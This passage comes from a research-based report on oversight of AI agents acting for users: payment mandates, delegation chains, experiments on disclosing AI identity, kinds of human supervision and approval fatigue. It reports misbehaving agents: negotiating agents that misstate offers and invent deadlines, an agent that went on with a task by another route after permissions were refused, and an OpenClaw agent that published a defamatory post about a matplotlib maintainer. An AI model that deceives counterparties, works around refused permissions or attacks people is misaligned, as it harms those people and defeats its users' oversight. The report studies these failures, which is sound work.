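3. If the cardholder set limits, the agent signs the exact purchase it has chosen. This signature is valid for about five minutes, and the agent sends the payment details to the card network and the checkout details to the merchant.

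The instruction "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99" needs only the first two layers, because the agent passes on the cardholder's decision. The instruction "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300" from a named shop needs all three. The seller can tell from the signatures whether the cardholder approved the exact purchase, as in AP2. Under Verifiable Intent, the cardholder's own device signs in both cases, whereas AP2 also lets an agent's provider sign on the user's behalf.

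The draft separates limits that software enforces, such as the amount and the merchant, from descriptions that it only records, such as brand, colour and size. An agent that bought the wrong size of shoe could therefore pass every automatic check, much like the agent that bought the non-refundable ticket.

Fourez (2026) announced the scheme on Mastercard's behalf in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, and said that merchants could use it to decide whether an autonomous purchase needs further confirmation. Mastercard planned to build it into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents.

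An individual draft submitted to the IETF objects instead that Verifiable Intent's limits all concern the transaction and ignore the circumstances when the agent acts. If the traveller's Friday meeting is cancelled at noon on Monday, an agent can still buy the ticket at three that afternoon with valid proof of authority.

The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry association best known for replacing passwords with passkeys, announced on 28 April 2026 that Google had contributed AP2 to it and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent. A working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is to develop the two schemes into common standards. A second group, whose first chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users authorise agents in general. One of its vice-chairs came from Amazon, which has fought in court to keep Perplexity's agent out of its store.

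Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes the two schemes as complementary. AP2 coordinates the companies in a purchase, and Verifiable Intent provides evidence of what the user approved. But they overlap considerably, because AP2's mandates are also signed evidence. The transfer should make it easier for Google's competitors to adopt AP2, although PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* observes that it also helps Google remain deeply embedded in the field.

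### Who bears the loss

Neither scheme determines who pays when something goes wrong. AP2 is meant to supply evidence, and each payment network sets its own liability terms in its contracts. AP2 version 0.2 explains how to verify the mandates and receipts in a dispute, but does not specify how long companies must keep them or how an adjudicator obtains them. Fourez promised that all parties could rely on a clear audit trail, but Mastercard's draft also puts dispute resolution outside its scope.

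The first version of AP2 included a non-binding guide to the evidence available in six common disputes. The table applies these disputes to the traveller's ticket and adds a seventh, about the non-refundable ticket.

| What went wrong | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| The traveller approved a Saturday flight by mistake | The traveller's signature on the Saturday flight |
| The agent paid $262 without new approval | A payment above the limit in the open mandate |
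| The agent bought a non-refundable ticket | A purchase within every limit |
| The airline took the money but provided no seat | Valid mandates and a payment, with no proof that the airline delivered |
| The traveller bought the ticket and later denied it | The traveller's signature on the ticket or the limits |
| A thief took over the traveller's account | Valid signatures, so the adjudicator must examine how the user logged in and signed |
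| An attacker altered the booking on its way to the airline | A signature that no longer fits the booking |

The evidence helps sellers most. An airline that kept the mandate for the Saturday flight could show that it sold exactly what the traveller approved. If the $262 payment went through despite the limit, the record would show that a company responsible for checking the limit had failed to do so, and an adjudicator could begin with that failure.

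Responsibility for the non-refundable ticket is harder to assign. The airline sold what its checkout described and the credential provider enforced the limit, so neither did anything wrong under the protocol. That leaves the traveller and the company behind the agent. Under the first version's general principle, a user, merchant or card issuer should be accountable in most cases, and the agent only if one of its important decisions was wrong. Choosing the wrong kind of ticket could count as such a decision, but the mandates wouldn't prove it. The traveller would need a record of the conversation in which they asked for a refundable ticket, and the agent's provider probably holds it.

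So the approach protects sellers from losses better than it protects users. A seller that checks the mandates properly has a good defence, but a traveller whose agent made a poor choice within its limits may have given up the easiest argument for a refund by signing the mandate.

### Dealings without a payment

Mandates first appear at checkout, but much of what agents do happens earlier or never involves a purchase. A guesthouse owner who haggles with an agent by email sees no mandate until they have agreed on a price.

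The agent could show the owner an open payment mandate at the start to prove it has money to spend, but that might reveal the most it can pay and weaken its bargaining position. The first version of AP2 listed real-time negotiation between buyers' and sellers' agents as a long-term goal. It also described a user who signs an offer to pay up to 20% extra for a jacket in an unavailable colour, which the seller's agent could use to find or make one. This would prove the customer is serious, but it assumes the customer doesn't mind the seller knowing the maximum price.

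Proof of authority to pay also doesn't help a website handle the load that agents place on it, whether or not they buy anything. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent that buys limited tickets the moment they go on sale. If 50,000 people send agents to the same sale, the site may crash even if every purchase is authorised.

An agent may need authority even when it isn't making a payment, such as when it cancels a hotel room, changes a medical appointment or accepts an apartment lease. AP2's designers suggest that its underlying method could extend beyond payments. A user would approve a mandate to cancel one booking, and the hotel would check it before acting. Someone would first have to define the mandate and persuade hotels to accept it. The method suits ordinary messages less well, because it's hard to specify in advance which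 sentences an agent may write.

### Chains of agents

A traveller's general assistant may pass the job to a specialist agent that only books flights. AP2's designers think one agent could pass a mandate to another, but version 0.2 leaves the rules for later. For now, an open mandate contains one agent's public key, so a specialist with a different key can't use it to buy the ticket.

Researchers have proposed ways to extend the chain. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes credentials that use cryptography to prevent an agent from passing on more authority than it has. If the traveller gives the assistant $250 to spend, the assistant can give the specialist a limit of $200, which the specialist can't raise. According to the survey, a language model may set this limit. The cryptography would then enforce the limit exactly, even if it were badly chosen.

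Narrowing each grant isn't always enough. The assistant might give $250 each to two rival flight specialists so that at least one finds a ticket. Each agent stays within its limit, but together they can spend $500 and leave the traveller with two tickets. To prevent this, someone has to keep a running total. Bounded Agents, a system the survey covers, records budgets and past actions so that it can reject combinations that break the rules.

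*Provable Authority* proposes something similar for organisations. It treats an agent as one of four kinds of party that can act for a company, and checks its authority against the same records that apply to human staff. Before each purchase, the system confirms that the authority is still valid, reserves the amount against both the per-transaction and overall limits, and only then issues a single-use credential. A company could use it to give a software travel agent the same spending limits as a human assistant.

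Withdrawing authority is also harder in a chain, because a traveller who cancels the trip may not know which specialists the assistant has hired. IETF's *AAP* (2026), an individual draft separate from Cruz's profile with the same abbreviation, proposes signed records of each transfer between agents, short-lived permissions, and a time limit for notifying every organisation involved of a cancellation. VERA, another system in the survey, handles agents that work for several people. If the traveller and a colleague have both authorised the same flight specialist and the traveller withdraws, the specialist keeps its access through the colleague's authorisation.

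## Whether knowing changes what counterparties do

Suppose the guesthouse owner learns at once that an AI agent is writing the traveller's emails. The owner might ask the traveller to confirm the dates, which is justified caution if agents sometimes get dates wrong. The owner might take $5 off the price instead of $15 because the request doesn't seem to come from a nice guest, which is an unjustified penalty if the agent's booking is as good as a person's. Or the owner might add a cleaning fee that a human guest would refuse, guessing that software will accept it, which is exploitation.

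Supporters of disclosure hope it will make counterparties more cautious, while people who use agents fear it will lead to penalties and exploitation. Trust could fall in any of these cases, so measuring trust alone doesn't show which one occurred. Experiments are more useful when they keep the agent's conduct the same under every label or check whether people's suspicion was right.

### Sales calls and cooperation games

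The most dramatic result comes from telephone sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, and the researchers varied whether and when customers learned that the caller was a bot, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Bots that did not disclose that they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing the bot at the start of the call cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%.

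Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The same bot had matched good salespeople when customers didn't know, so those who knew seem to have penalized it for being a bot. But the study measured purchases, not whether customers were better off for buying, and someone who turns down an unsolicited financial product has not necessarily made a mistake.

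The effect was weaker when the bot disclosed later in the call and when customers had used AI before. The EU has since ruled out late disclosure by requiring notice no later than the first contact. Far more people have used AI now than in 2019, so the same announcement would probably reduce sales less today. Recent evidence on sales is more limited. Católica Porto Business School's *When Sales Agents Aren't Human* summarises three experiments in which people ordered pizza from a live chatbot that disclosed in different ways that it was not human. The full study, *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents* (2025), concludes that some consumers are especially likely to react badly, and links this to speciesism, a prejudice against non-humans.

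In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues more clearly separated the effect of what people are told about a partner from the effect of how the partner behaves. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. About half played with a person and half with a bot. In each half, the researchers told some players the truth about their partner and told the others the opposite.

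People cooperated slightly more with bots (46% of the time) than with humans (41%). But people who believed their partner was a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, whether or not it was one. This also hurt them, because players who cooperated more tended to earn more. Telling another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human made essentially no difference.

The label had no significant effect on the first move, but it did by the second. When a partner keeps defecting, the bot's algorithm lowers its expected payoff and becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. A partner's initial prejudice can therefore make the bot less cooperative later.

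In 2021, Karpus and colleagues reported that Americans exploited AI partners: they expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a person, but gave less in return. They called this algorithm exploitation. A follow-up, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), compared the choices of 604 people in the United States and 600 in Japan who played the same one-off games for money. The Japanese participants cooperated with AI agents as much as with humans. Labelling an agent as AI may therefore lose its user money in the United States but not in Japan.

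### Bargaining with a labelled agent

Haggling over a room is closer to a bargaining game than to a prisoner's dilemma. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 Americans into groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had 12 points to divide, worth real money, and any two players could agree on a split and leave out the third. Players saw each opponent labelled "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person, and nobody knew their own label.

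In mixed groups, AI-labelled players earned about 18% less per round than human-labelled players (£0.725 against £0.879 on average). When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers gave the human-labelled opponent 3.33 points and the AI-labelled one 2.39. AI-labelled players were also left out of deals slightly more often, but 71% of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined.

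People made every decision under the same rules, so the machines' actual behavior cannot explain the gap. The gap is therefore a penalty, although the players may have expected an AI to bargain differently. The evidence for exploitation is weaker. In two-player deals, people kept 5.37 points with an AI partner and 5.26 with a human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Godazgar and colleagues also told half the groups that some players might be AI agents, and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was £0.160 with independent agents and £0.148 with delegates. The study narrowly failed to rule out a small difference between the two, but naming a human beneficiary clearly did not remove the penalty. This is discouraging for the EU's idea that an agent should identify whom it acts for, at least if the aim is to get the traveller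 a fair price. The result is little evidence about supervision, because someone who has delegated a decision may be watching the AI closely or not at all.

*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) calls the evidence on bargaining with human and AI counterparts mixed. Godazgar and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which AI agents overcame the penalty by acting fairly, but not by acting selfishly or altruistically. They also cite work by Jiang and colleagues in which people learned over repeated dealings to prefer trustworthy AI partners, though the players in their own experiment showed no such learning over ten rounds. A guesthouse owner who deals with a traveller's agent only once has even less chance to learn that it is fair.

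### When a label makes people more careful

An AI label would be worth some of these drawbacks if it made people catch more errors. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues tested this in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) with 505 American adults, who each rated the logic of 32 news article comments on a scale of 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Different groups saw the same comments with different authorship labels.

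| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments got similar ratings under every label, so the AI label did not make readers more careful than no label did. The labels that put a human in charge made readers less careful, and those readers finished about three minutes sooner. If this carries over to agents, an agent that falsely claims to be a person does more harm than one that says nothing.

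Simple labels also had little effect in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with a chatbot that flattered its users. A notice that the system was AI did not measurably change what people thought of it. A warning about the flattery slightly lowered their moral trust in the chatbot, by 0.18 standard deviations, but hardly changed how much it influenced them.

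More specific information has worked better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that pointed out an AI agent's manipulative tactics. People who saw these disclosures changed their beliefs less, and their intention to rely on the agent's advice was about half a standard deviation lower. Their caution was justified, because the agent was manipulating them.

People may also become more cautious without losing trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news articles with no notice of AI use, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Both notices led them to check sources more often, but only the detailed one lowered their trust. The sample is small, so this is suggestive at best.

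The guesthouse owner would probably benefit more from a warning such as "this agent sometimes confuses check-in and check-out dates" than from the words "AI agent". Knowing whether the agent is supervised could also help, because the owner could then judge whether someone is likely to notice a mistake.

### Being told that a person is involved

Few experiments vary whether a person supervises the AI instead of comparing AI with humans, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. To fill it, researchers would tell every participant they were dealing with an AI agent, tell only some of them that a person was reviewing its actions, and record what participants did.

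The closest evidence comes from a 2019 field experiment on customer service, reported in *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023). It covered 8,966 customers who contacted a telecommunications company through its website. The software introduced itself to all of them as "Lisa, an automated chatbot", so they knew they were talking to a machine. Employees took over whenever the software's confidence that it had understood a message was below 95%. Lisa told some customers at the start that, if it didn't know the answer, "my human colleague will read your message".

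Those customers wrote longer and more natural messages, averaging 8.8 words instead of 7.1. The chatbot understood such messages less well, so employees had to send 1.03 replies per chat instead of 0.74. An exploratory estimate put the resulting increase in the cost of human involvement at 38–70%. A second experiment, with 288 people, found that people changed their style because they wanted to make a good impression on whoever might be reading.

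Current language models handle long sentences easily, so the extra workload may have mostly disappeared. People probably still want to make a good impression, though, so an owner might hesitate to invent a cleaning fee if the traveller could be reading. Signalling supervision could therefore reduce exploitation. But Lisa's customers wanted help from the company, and the human was an employee who might answer them, whereas the owner would be deciding what terms to offer an agent whose user might be watching.

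Medical studies come closer to telling participants about human review, though most ask them to rate imagined situations. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical answers to patients' questions, attributed to a doctor, an AI, or both together. In the second of their two studies, they described the joint answers as a chatbot's, revised and supplemented by a licensed doctor.

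People rated the AI's advice as less reliable and less empathetic than the doctor's, and adding the doctor's review did not improve the ratings. They were also less willing to follow the AI's advice. However, the share who chose to save a link to the service did not differ significantly between the reviewed AI (22.9%), the doctor (19.3%) and the AI alone (18.5%). People's opinions of supervised AI may not predict whether they will use it.

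Saying that a human reviewed the work doesn't restore trust in the workplace either. In the University of Arizona article *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, which found that people trust someone less after that person admits using AI. Trust still fell when the person added that a human had reviewed the output. It fell further if somebody else exposed the AI use, which gives people a reason to disclose if they expect to get caught.

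People may think less of someone who uses AI, even when that person is plainly in charge. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults judged doctors who used AI to be less competent and less trustworthy, and were less willing to book an appointment with them, even if the doctors used AI only for administration. The size of such effects varies, though. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* found that whether advice seemed intuitive mattered more than whether it was attributed to a nurse or an AI.

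The wording of a disclosure may matter as much as the facts. Nahar and colleagues found that readers took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by AI, and "AI with human assistance" to mean an AI's ideas polished by a person. Only the first wording made readers less wary. A deployer that wanted to reassure sellers would therefore have a reason to write "Anna is booking this with AI help" instead of "an AI is booking this and Anna is checking", even if Anna did the same work in both cases.

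### Supervised agents can be harder opponents

Knowing that an agent is supervised should reassure counterparties only if supervised agents treat them better. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found some evidence in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* that supervised agents treat them worse. They ran 11,200 negotiations between AI agents, using seven games and eight models. In some negotiations, both agents worked alone from written instructions. In others, one agent could consult a user simulated by another AI model, and needed that user's consent before closing a deal.

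Sides with a user earned 13.7% more on average. Their agents usually conceded in smaller steps, and they presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17% of negotiations, up from 3%. Misconduct toward the other side, such as misstating earlier offers or inventing a deadline, rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. Longer negotiations explained only about a third of that increase. The misconduct brought no measurable advantage, so it was more likely a mistake than a strategy.

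When the user merely replied "I'll leave it to you", earnings did not rise, but the misconduct rate was still 3.7%. An owner might therefore be wrong to relax on hearing that the traveller was available. However, the simulated user could not see the two agents' messages and had to rely on the agent's reports. A traveller who reads the emails might catch a false claim before it reaches the owner.

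The effect also depended on the model. Misconduct by Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 3.4% to 12.9% when a user was present, while GPT-5.6 Terra showed no significant change. Someone bargaining with an agent might therefore learn more from the name of its model than from its supervision status, which is an argument for identifiers.

Pan and colleagues measured how a user's presence affects an agent, not how the other side responds when it learns that the user is present. If the other side is also an AI agent, it may respond differently from a person. The three language models that Nahar and colleagues tested rated the same comments about equally however they were labeled. But judging an argument is different from setting a price, and an airline could instruct its sales agent to charge unsupervised agents more.

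### Lamps on self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest real case of a machine signalling to strangers whether a person is in control. Mercedes-Benz developed turquoise lamps that light up when a car's automated driving system is on and go out when the driver takes over. California and Nevada approved them in December 2023, California only for test vehicles. One purpose is to show police officers that a driver looking at a screen may legally do so.

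In a British survey by Jack Stilgoe of University College London and colleagues, 87% of about 4,800 members of the public agreed that other road users must be able to tell when a vehicle is driving itself. Among a smaller group of experts, 44% agreed.

The survey measured what people want, not what they would do. A driver who sees the lamps might leave extra room, which is sensible if automated cars brake unexpectedly. Another might cut in front because an automated car will reliably give way, the same exploitation Karpus and colleagues found in their games. To tell which is more common, researchers would need to compare how people drive around the same car with its lamps on and off.

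The mode an agent was in can also affect who is liable afterwards. Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in charge of a vehicle from criminal liability for how it drives itself, and that responsibility passes to the manufacturer or software developer. Interface proposes a similar shift for AI agents, with developers bearing more liability as autonomy increases, and recommends clear indicators of actions an agent takes.

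Under such a rule, the guesthouse owner would have a reason to find out an agent's mode even if it didn't affect the negotiation, because the mode would determine whom to pursue over a false booking. A reliable log would be enough for that. The owner would need a live signal only to act differently before the deal closes.

The lamp shows other drivers that the car is driving itself, but not whether the person in the seat is ready to take over. Similarly, a label that gives an agent's autonomy level doesn't show whether a person is ready to take over from the agent.

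### What companies do when they can choose

Intercom used to automatically mark messages from Fin, its customer-service agent, as AI. It now lets businesses choose whether to show the label, according to Intercom's *AI Agent Disclosure*. In live chat, the "AI Agent" label is on by default for businesses that were using Fin there by 10 July 2025 and off by default for those that started later. Intercom made the same change on 30 July to the version of Fin that works with other companies' software, according to Fin's help page.

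The company still encourages disclosure. New live-chat customers get a ready-made greeting that introduces Fin as an AI agent and invites people to ask for the human team, although businesses can rewrite it. Emails carry an AI footer by default. Intercom recommends using at least one form of disclosure in chat, and its contract makes businesses responsible for telling their customers. But a business that rewrites the greeting and never checks the label setting could end up giving no notice. The defaults therefore matter, as they did for the AutoGen developers, who mostly kept the oversight settings they were given.

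Fin's own test gives little reason to hide the AI. Adding the standard greeting, which discloses the AI and offers human help, did not significantly change how many conversations Fin resolved, and it raised customer satisfaction, though the company gives no figures. Customers may have liked the offer of human help more than the disclosure.

This is a much smaller effect than losing four sales in five. People who contact support want their problem solved and have little reason to leave because the helper is a machine, while people who get a sales call can just hang up. Disclosure can even help in support. *Trust me, I'm a bot* (Mozafari and colleagues) found that it improved customer retention when the chatbot failed to solve the problem, though it reduced retention in critical services by lowering trust. A traveller's agent that asks a guesthouse for a discount is probably more like the salesperson.

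Fin's standard notices disclose only that it is a machine and that users can ask for a person. They don't disclose whether anyone is reading the conversation as it happens.

### An experiment that could settle it

A good test could use real bookings without lying to anyone. Travellers who want a room would send agents to haggle with guesthouses, and every agent would introduce itself as AI. The researchers would randomly choose which agents have a traveller reading each exchange and ready to step in. They would also randomly choose which owners to tell, truthfully, whether a traveller is supervising. That makes four groups and allows three useful comparisons.

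| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Supervised agents: owners who know versus owners who don't | How owners respond to learning that a person is watching |
| Unsupervised agents: owners who know versus owners who don't | How owners respond to learning that nobody is watching |
| Owners who know nothing: supervised versus unsupervised agents | Whether supervision really changes the agents' conduct |

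The researchers would record prices, refusals, requests for confirmation, surprise charges and bookings that later went wrong. Caution would be justified if owners who knew that nobody was supervising the agent checked more and lost less money. Worse prices from these owners would be a penalty if unsupervised agents caused no more trouble than supervised ones. If owners were exploiting the agents, they would add more surprise charges when they knew that nobody was supervising, and fewer when they knew that somebody was.

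A sample of several thousand negotiations would be enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² negotiations, where *p* is the average rate of the outcome. If owners accept about half of all offers, detecting a change of five percentage points takes 16 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 1,600 negotiations per group, or 6,400 across four groups, which is about the size of the 2019 sales study. Detecting a rise in misconduct as large as the one Pan and colleagues found, from 2.6% to 5.5%, would take about 740 per group.

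Researchers could then repeat the experiment with sellers' AI agents in place of the owners. That would cost much less, and it would test whether the agents bargain differently when told that a person is watching the other side.

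## What "a human is supervising" can mean

In the booking experiment, supervision would always mean that a traveller reads each exchange and is ready to step in. Deployers can use the word much more loosely. A company could claim human supervision both for an agent whose user approves every email and for one whose user starts it on Monday and checks the results on Friday. The guesthouse owner learns something from the claim only if it has a definite meaning.

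### Five kinds of supervision

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, most of them at Microsoft, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). They found at least four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. Limits set beforehand, such as the traveller's $250 ceiling, mostly concern what the agent is authorised to do. The five arrangements below are a more useful distinction for an outsider. Suppose the agent has just offered the owner $95 for a night in August.

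| Arrangement | What the person does | What the owner can reasonably rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Agrees to every message or payment before it goes out | A person agreed to this offer, though perhaps without reading it closely |
| Approval of a plan | Agrees to the steps in advance, then leaves | The traveller wanted a room roughly like this one, but may not know the price or terms |
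| Live monitoring | Watches the agent and can stop it | Someone may interrupt an obvious blunder, but silence doesn't mean that they agreed to the offer |
| Sampling afterwards | Reads some of the finished conversations | The deployer will probably notice a mistake that the agent keeps making, but may never see this booking |
| A reachable person | Does nothing until someone gets in touch | Somebody can answer a question or sort out a problem, if they reply in time |

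Live monitoring is the hardest of these for the owner to interpret, because an approval happens at a particular moment and can leave a record, but a traveller who watches without intervening leaves none. Monitoring also works better for slow tasks than for quick ones. A traveller can stop an agent halfway through a long form but has no time to stop it from sending an email.

Someone the owner can reach may be the most help, even though being reachable is the weakest form of supervision. If the agent books the wrong week, the owner needs someone who can correct the booking, and it matters little whether that person was watching when the mistake happened.

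### How people supervise agents in practice

The largest body of data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

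Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, and argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as the company acknowledges. In the remaining 91% of turns, which were uninterrupted, the data are the same whether the user watched closely or left the room. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy to sit through, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes.

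All these figures are from before auto mode became the usual default, so the share of sessions without manual approval is presumably much higher now.

Developers' accounts are similarly mixed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, which allowed several answers, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 30.8% review changes step by step. But 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. The same person may do all of these in a week, depending on the risk of the task and how close the deadline is.

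Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models, and estimated that 73% of their tool calls (individual actions such as running a command or sending a message) had a human in the loop in some way. Involvement was lower for complex goals (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). These figures are upper bounds, because the AI model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

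The averages are weak evidence of how people supervise agents that deal with outsiders. Nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where users can test the work before anyone else sees it. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of an email to a customer, and a message to a guesthouse owner belongs in the same group.

### What approvals miss

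Even when people must approve each action, they approve nearly everything. Claude Code's users accept 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But when human testers were shown 1,053 dangerous commands, they blocked only 143, or 13.6%, while the automated check in auto mode blocked 937. These figures come from the developer website Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's results. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, since it was explaining why it had made auto mode the default.

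The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of decline approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But fatigue can't explain why the testers missed about 83% at the start. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, may account for some of these misses, and some commands may have been too well disguised.

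In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Another did refuse several requests, but the agent stopped asking and carried on with the task another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method still respected the refusals.

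People who don't work in software face the same problem with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time. They most often approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many may have found helpful, but they still approved the other six about a third of the time.

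Another group of participants could set rules in advance for whether the agent could take each kind of action, could not, or had to ask first. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. Participants reported a high level of control under every design. So a traveller can truthfully tell an owner "my agent checks with me before it pays" and still approve payments that go beyond the original request.

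Some prompts don't contain enough information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had switched approvals off, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with a few reports in both groups. In one case the agent asked to run a setup script. Approving that looks routine, but it permits whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. A request to pay $95 for a room looks fine unless the traveller remembers that the agent booked another room for the same night an hour ago.

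People may think more when approving a plan than when approving a single action. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. Plans also leave more room for disagreement than routine commands do, so attention doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, an owner might learn more from approving one plan, such as "book a quiet room for under $100", than from approving 20 single clicks.

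### Forty agents and one reviewer

Companies that run many agents can spread one supervisor very thinly. Suppose a travel company has forty agents, each of which sends one reviewer six requests an hour:

40 agents × 6 requests = 240 requests an hour

3,600 seconds ÷ 240 requests = 15 seconds per request

That leaves no time for breaks or difficult cases. Requests also tend to arrive in bunches, so a reviewer who took the full fifteen seconds on each would fall behind, and in practice has to be faster. Yan's participants, who had no queue, spent about eight seconds on each decision. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers were blocking only 5% of dangerous commands. At fifteen seconds each, the reviewer would reach that number of prompts in 12.5 minutes.

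If a proper review takes a minute, one person can supervise only ten of these agents, and the company needs four reviewers. It could instead reduce the number of decisions to one plan per agent per hour, which would give a single reviewer 90 seconds for each plan.

Sampling gives the reviewer much more time for each action. Someone who reads a random 5% of the 240 actions afterwards can spend five minutes on each. The reviewer has only a one in 20 chance of seeing any particular booking, but if an agent makes the same mistake in 60 bookings, the chance of seeing at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. So the company might protect guesthouses as a group better by sampling than by rushing through approvals, though an individual owner with a wrong booking would have to complain.

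### An agent attacks a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to its code. The project requires new code to have a human in the loop who can show that they understand the change. Shambaugh saw that the account belonged to an AI agent and closed the request. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he recounts that the agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom".

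Shambaugh could tell that he was dealing with a machine. The agent described itself as an AI, and Willison (2026) noticed a suspicious series of crustacean emoji in its profile, a sign of OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. Shambaugh later saw from its public activity record that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. He took this as good evidence that it was acting autonomously at the time.

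The record did not show whose computer the agent ran on, which model it used, what instructions it had or whether someone had ordered the attack. A person can give an order in a minute and leave the agent to work alone for the rest of the 59 hours.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator's statement, which Shambaugh published, described "five to ten word replies with min supervision". When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reviewing the post before it went up, and said they responded to the later criticism only by telling the agent to "act more professional". They did not explain why they left it running for another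 six days.

None of this is easy to check. One line of the statement reads as if the operator did tell the agent what to say, apparently because the word "not" is missing. The agent could edit the file that defined its personality, and the operator said they didn't know when some of the more combative lines were added. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI.

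The operator could have claimed throughout that a human was supervising the agent, since they followed its blog, exchanged messages with it and could have shut it down. The claim would have been true in a weak sense but useless to Shambaugh, who needed to know whether a person had directed the attack and who was responsible for it.

Shambaugh thinks the first question matters less than people assume, because the target suffers the same harm whether the operator is malicious or negligent. He called for rules that would make agents traceable to their operators and hold those operators liable. Whether the operator ordered the attack still matters for blame, since ordering one is worse than failing to notice it. But a victim who can reach the operator can at least demand that the post be taken down, then argue about who ordered it.

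### Does the label mislead?

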